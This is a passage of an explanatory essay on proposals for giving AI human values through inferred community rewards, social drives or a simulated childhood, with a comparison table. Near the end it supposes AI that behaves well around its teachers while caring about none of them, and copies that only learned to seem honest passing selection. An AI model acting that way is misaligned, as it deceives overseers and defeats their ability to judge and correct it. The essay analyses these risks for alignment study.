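
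Players' generosity also changed easily. In the second round, players switched to the harder kitchen, and the computer helped a random half of them. Those players shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. The difference between Latino and White players was statistically significant only in the first round. An AI that learned from the first round may have learned less about people's lasting values than about a habit they bring to a new game.

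The comparison with children is also loose. A child starts with rewards of her own and comes to care what her family thinks, whereas this AI received a table of numbers that the researchers had inferred from other people's choices. The method might predict well what a community expects, but it would copy the community's cruelty as readily as its kindness, and it doesn't show how an AI would come to care about the community.

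### Giving an AI a childhood

In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri imagines an AI with something like a loving family, playmates it must learn to get on with, and a wider society to join. Viteri disagrees with the many alignment researchers who would expect this AI to turn out alien anyway, arguing that the training data and procedure matter more than whether the learner is made of neurons or transistors.

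Viteri argues that only a small range of minds work well. For example, different image-recognition networks tend to learn the same curve detectors. Values are made out of concepts, so Viteri expects similar pressures to narrow the range of values too. Octopuses that built language models would first have needed computers, factories and worldwide trade, all of which require cooperation in huge groups. Viteri thinks this cooperation would have given them reasonably human values.

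Viteri also lists reasons for doubt. Language models that have only learned to predict text do seem alien, computers are much faster than brains at many tasks, and the two may learn differently. The difference in speed is the most worrying, because an AI could become able to destroy people long before any pressure to cooperate had made it wise. Viteri imagines such an AI later regretting that it killed people in its teenage years.

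Viteri acknowledges a gap in the octopus argument. A civilization devoted to making paperclips could also cooperate well, so cooperation doesn't necessarily lead to human values. Viteri leaves that argument for later, and the essay contains no training design or experiment.

*Endogenous alignment* points to a more basic problem, which is that the effect of an upbringing depends on the learner's brain. Adults teach one-year-olds to say "please" and not to hit, mostly through rewards and punishments, and this works because children have instincts that make them teachable this way. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee called Gua and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son. Gua learned to eat with a spoon and to respond to many spoken phrases, but unlike the boy, she never learned to speak.

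A language model has one advantage over Gua because it has already learned to imitate people before its "childhood" begins. Engineers could also leave out some human instincts. An AI doesn't need, for example, the drive towards independence that may be why toddlers go through a stage of refusing everything. But a model that can already imitate a well-brought-up child may only learn to imitate one better from its upbringing.

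### What each proposal assumes about people

| Proposal | Account of human values behind it | What happens if the account is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce how rewards build values (Pope and Turner) | Experiential: a few simple rewards and ordinary experience explain most values | The AI would lack whatever the missing innate drives supply, possibly including kindness |
| Add social drives (Byrnes) | Experiential, with innate social rewards that do much of the work | If kindness comes mainly from language and culture, the drives are unnecessary; if it needs many more innate mechanisms, they are too few |
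| Build many separate drives (Miller) | Evolutionary: selection produced specialized motives | Engineers would add complexity, and new conflicts between drives, for little benefit |
| Infer a culture's reward function (Oliveira and colleagues) | Developmental: people absorb values from their community | The AI could still copy what it saw, but might misjudge how the same people would act elsewhere |
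| Provide a childhood (Viteri) | Developmental: upbringing matters more than the learner's make-up | The AI might behave well around its teachers and care about none of them |

Twin studies are some evidence against the last proposal, because growing up in the same home has little lasting effect on most adult values. But a parent's praise competes with rewards from the child's own brain, whereas AI engineers decide every reward the AI gets in training. Engineers could therefore influence an AI's values far more than any parent influences a child's, for better or worse.

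Chance could undermine all of these proposals. If it matters as much in training a network as it did in the cloned fish, the same rewards and lessons might produce an honest AI one time and a deceptive one the next. Engineers, unlike parents, can train several copies and keep the best. But they would have to choose by watching how the copies behaved, and a copy that had only learned to seem honest could do as well as an honest one.
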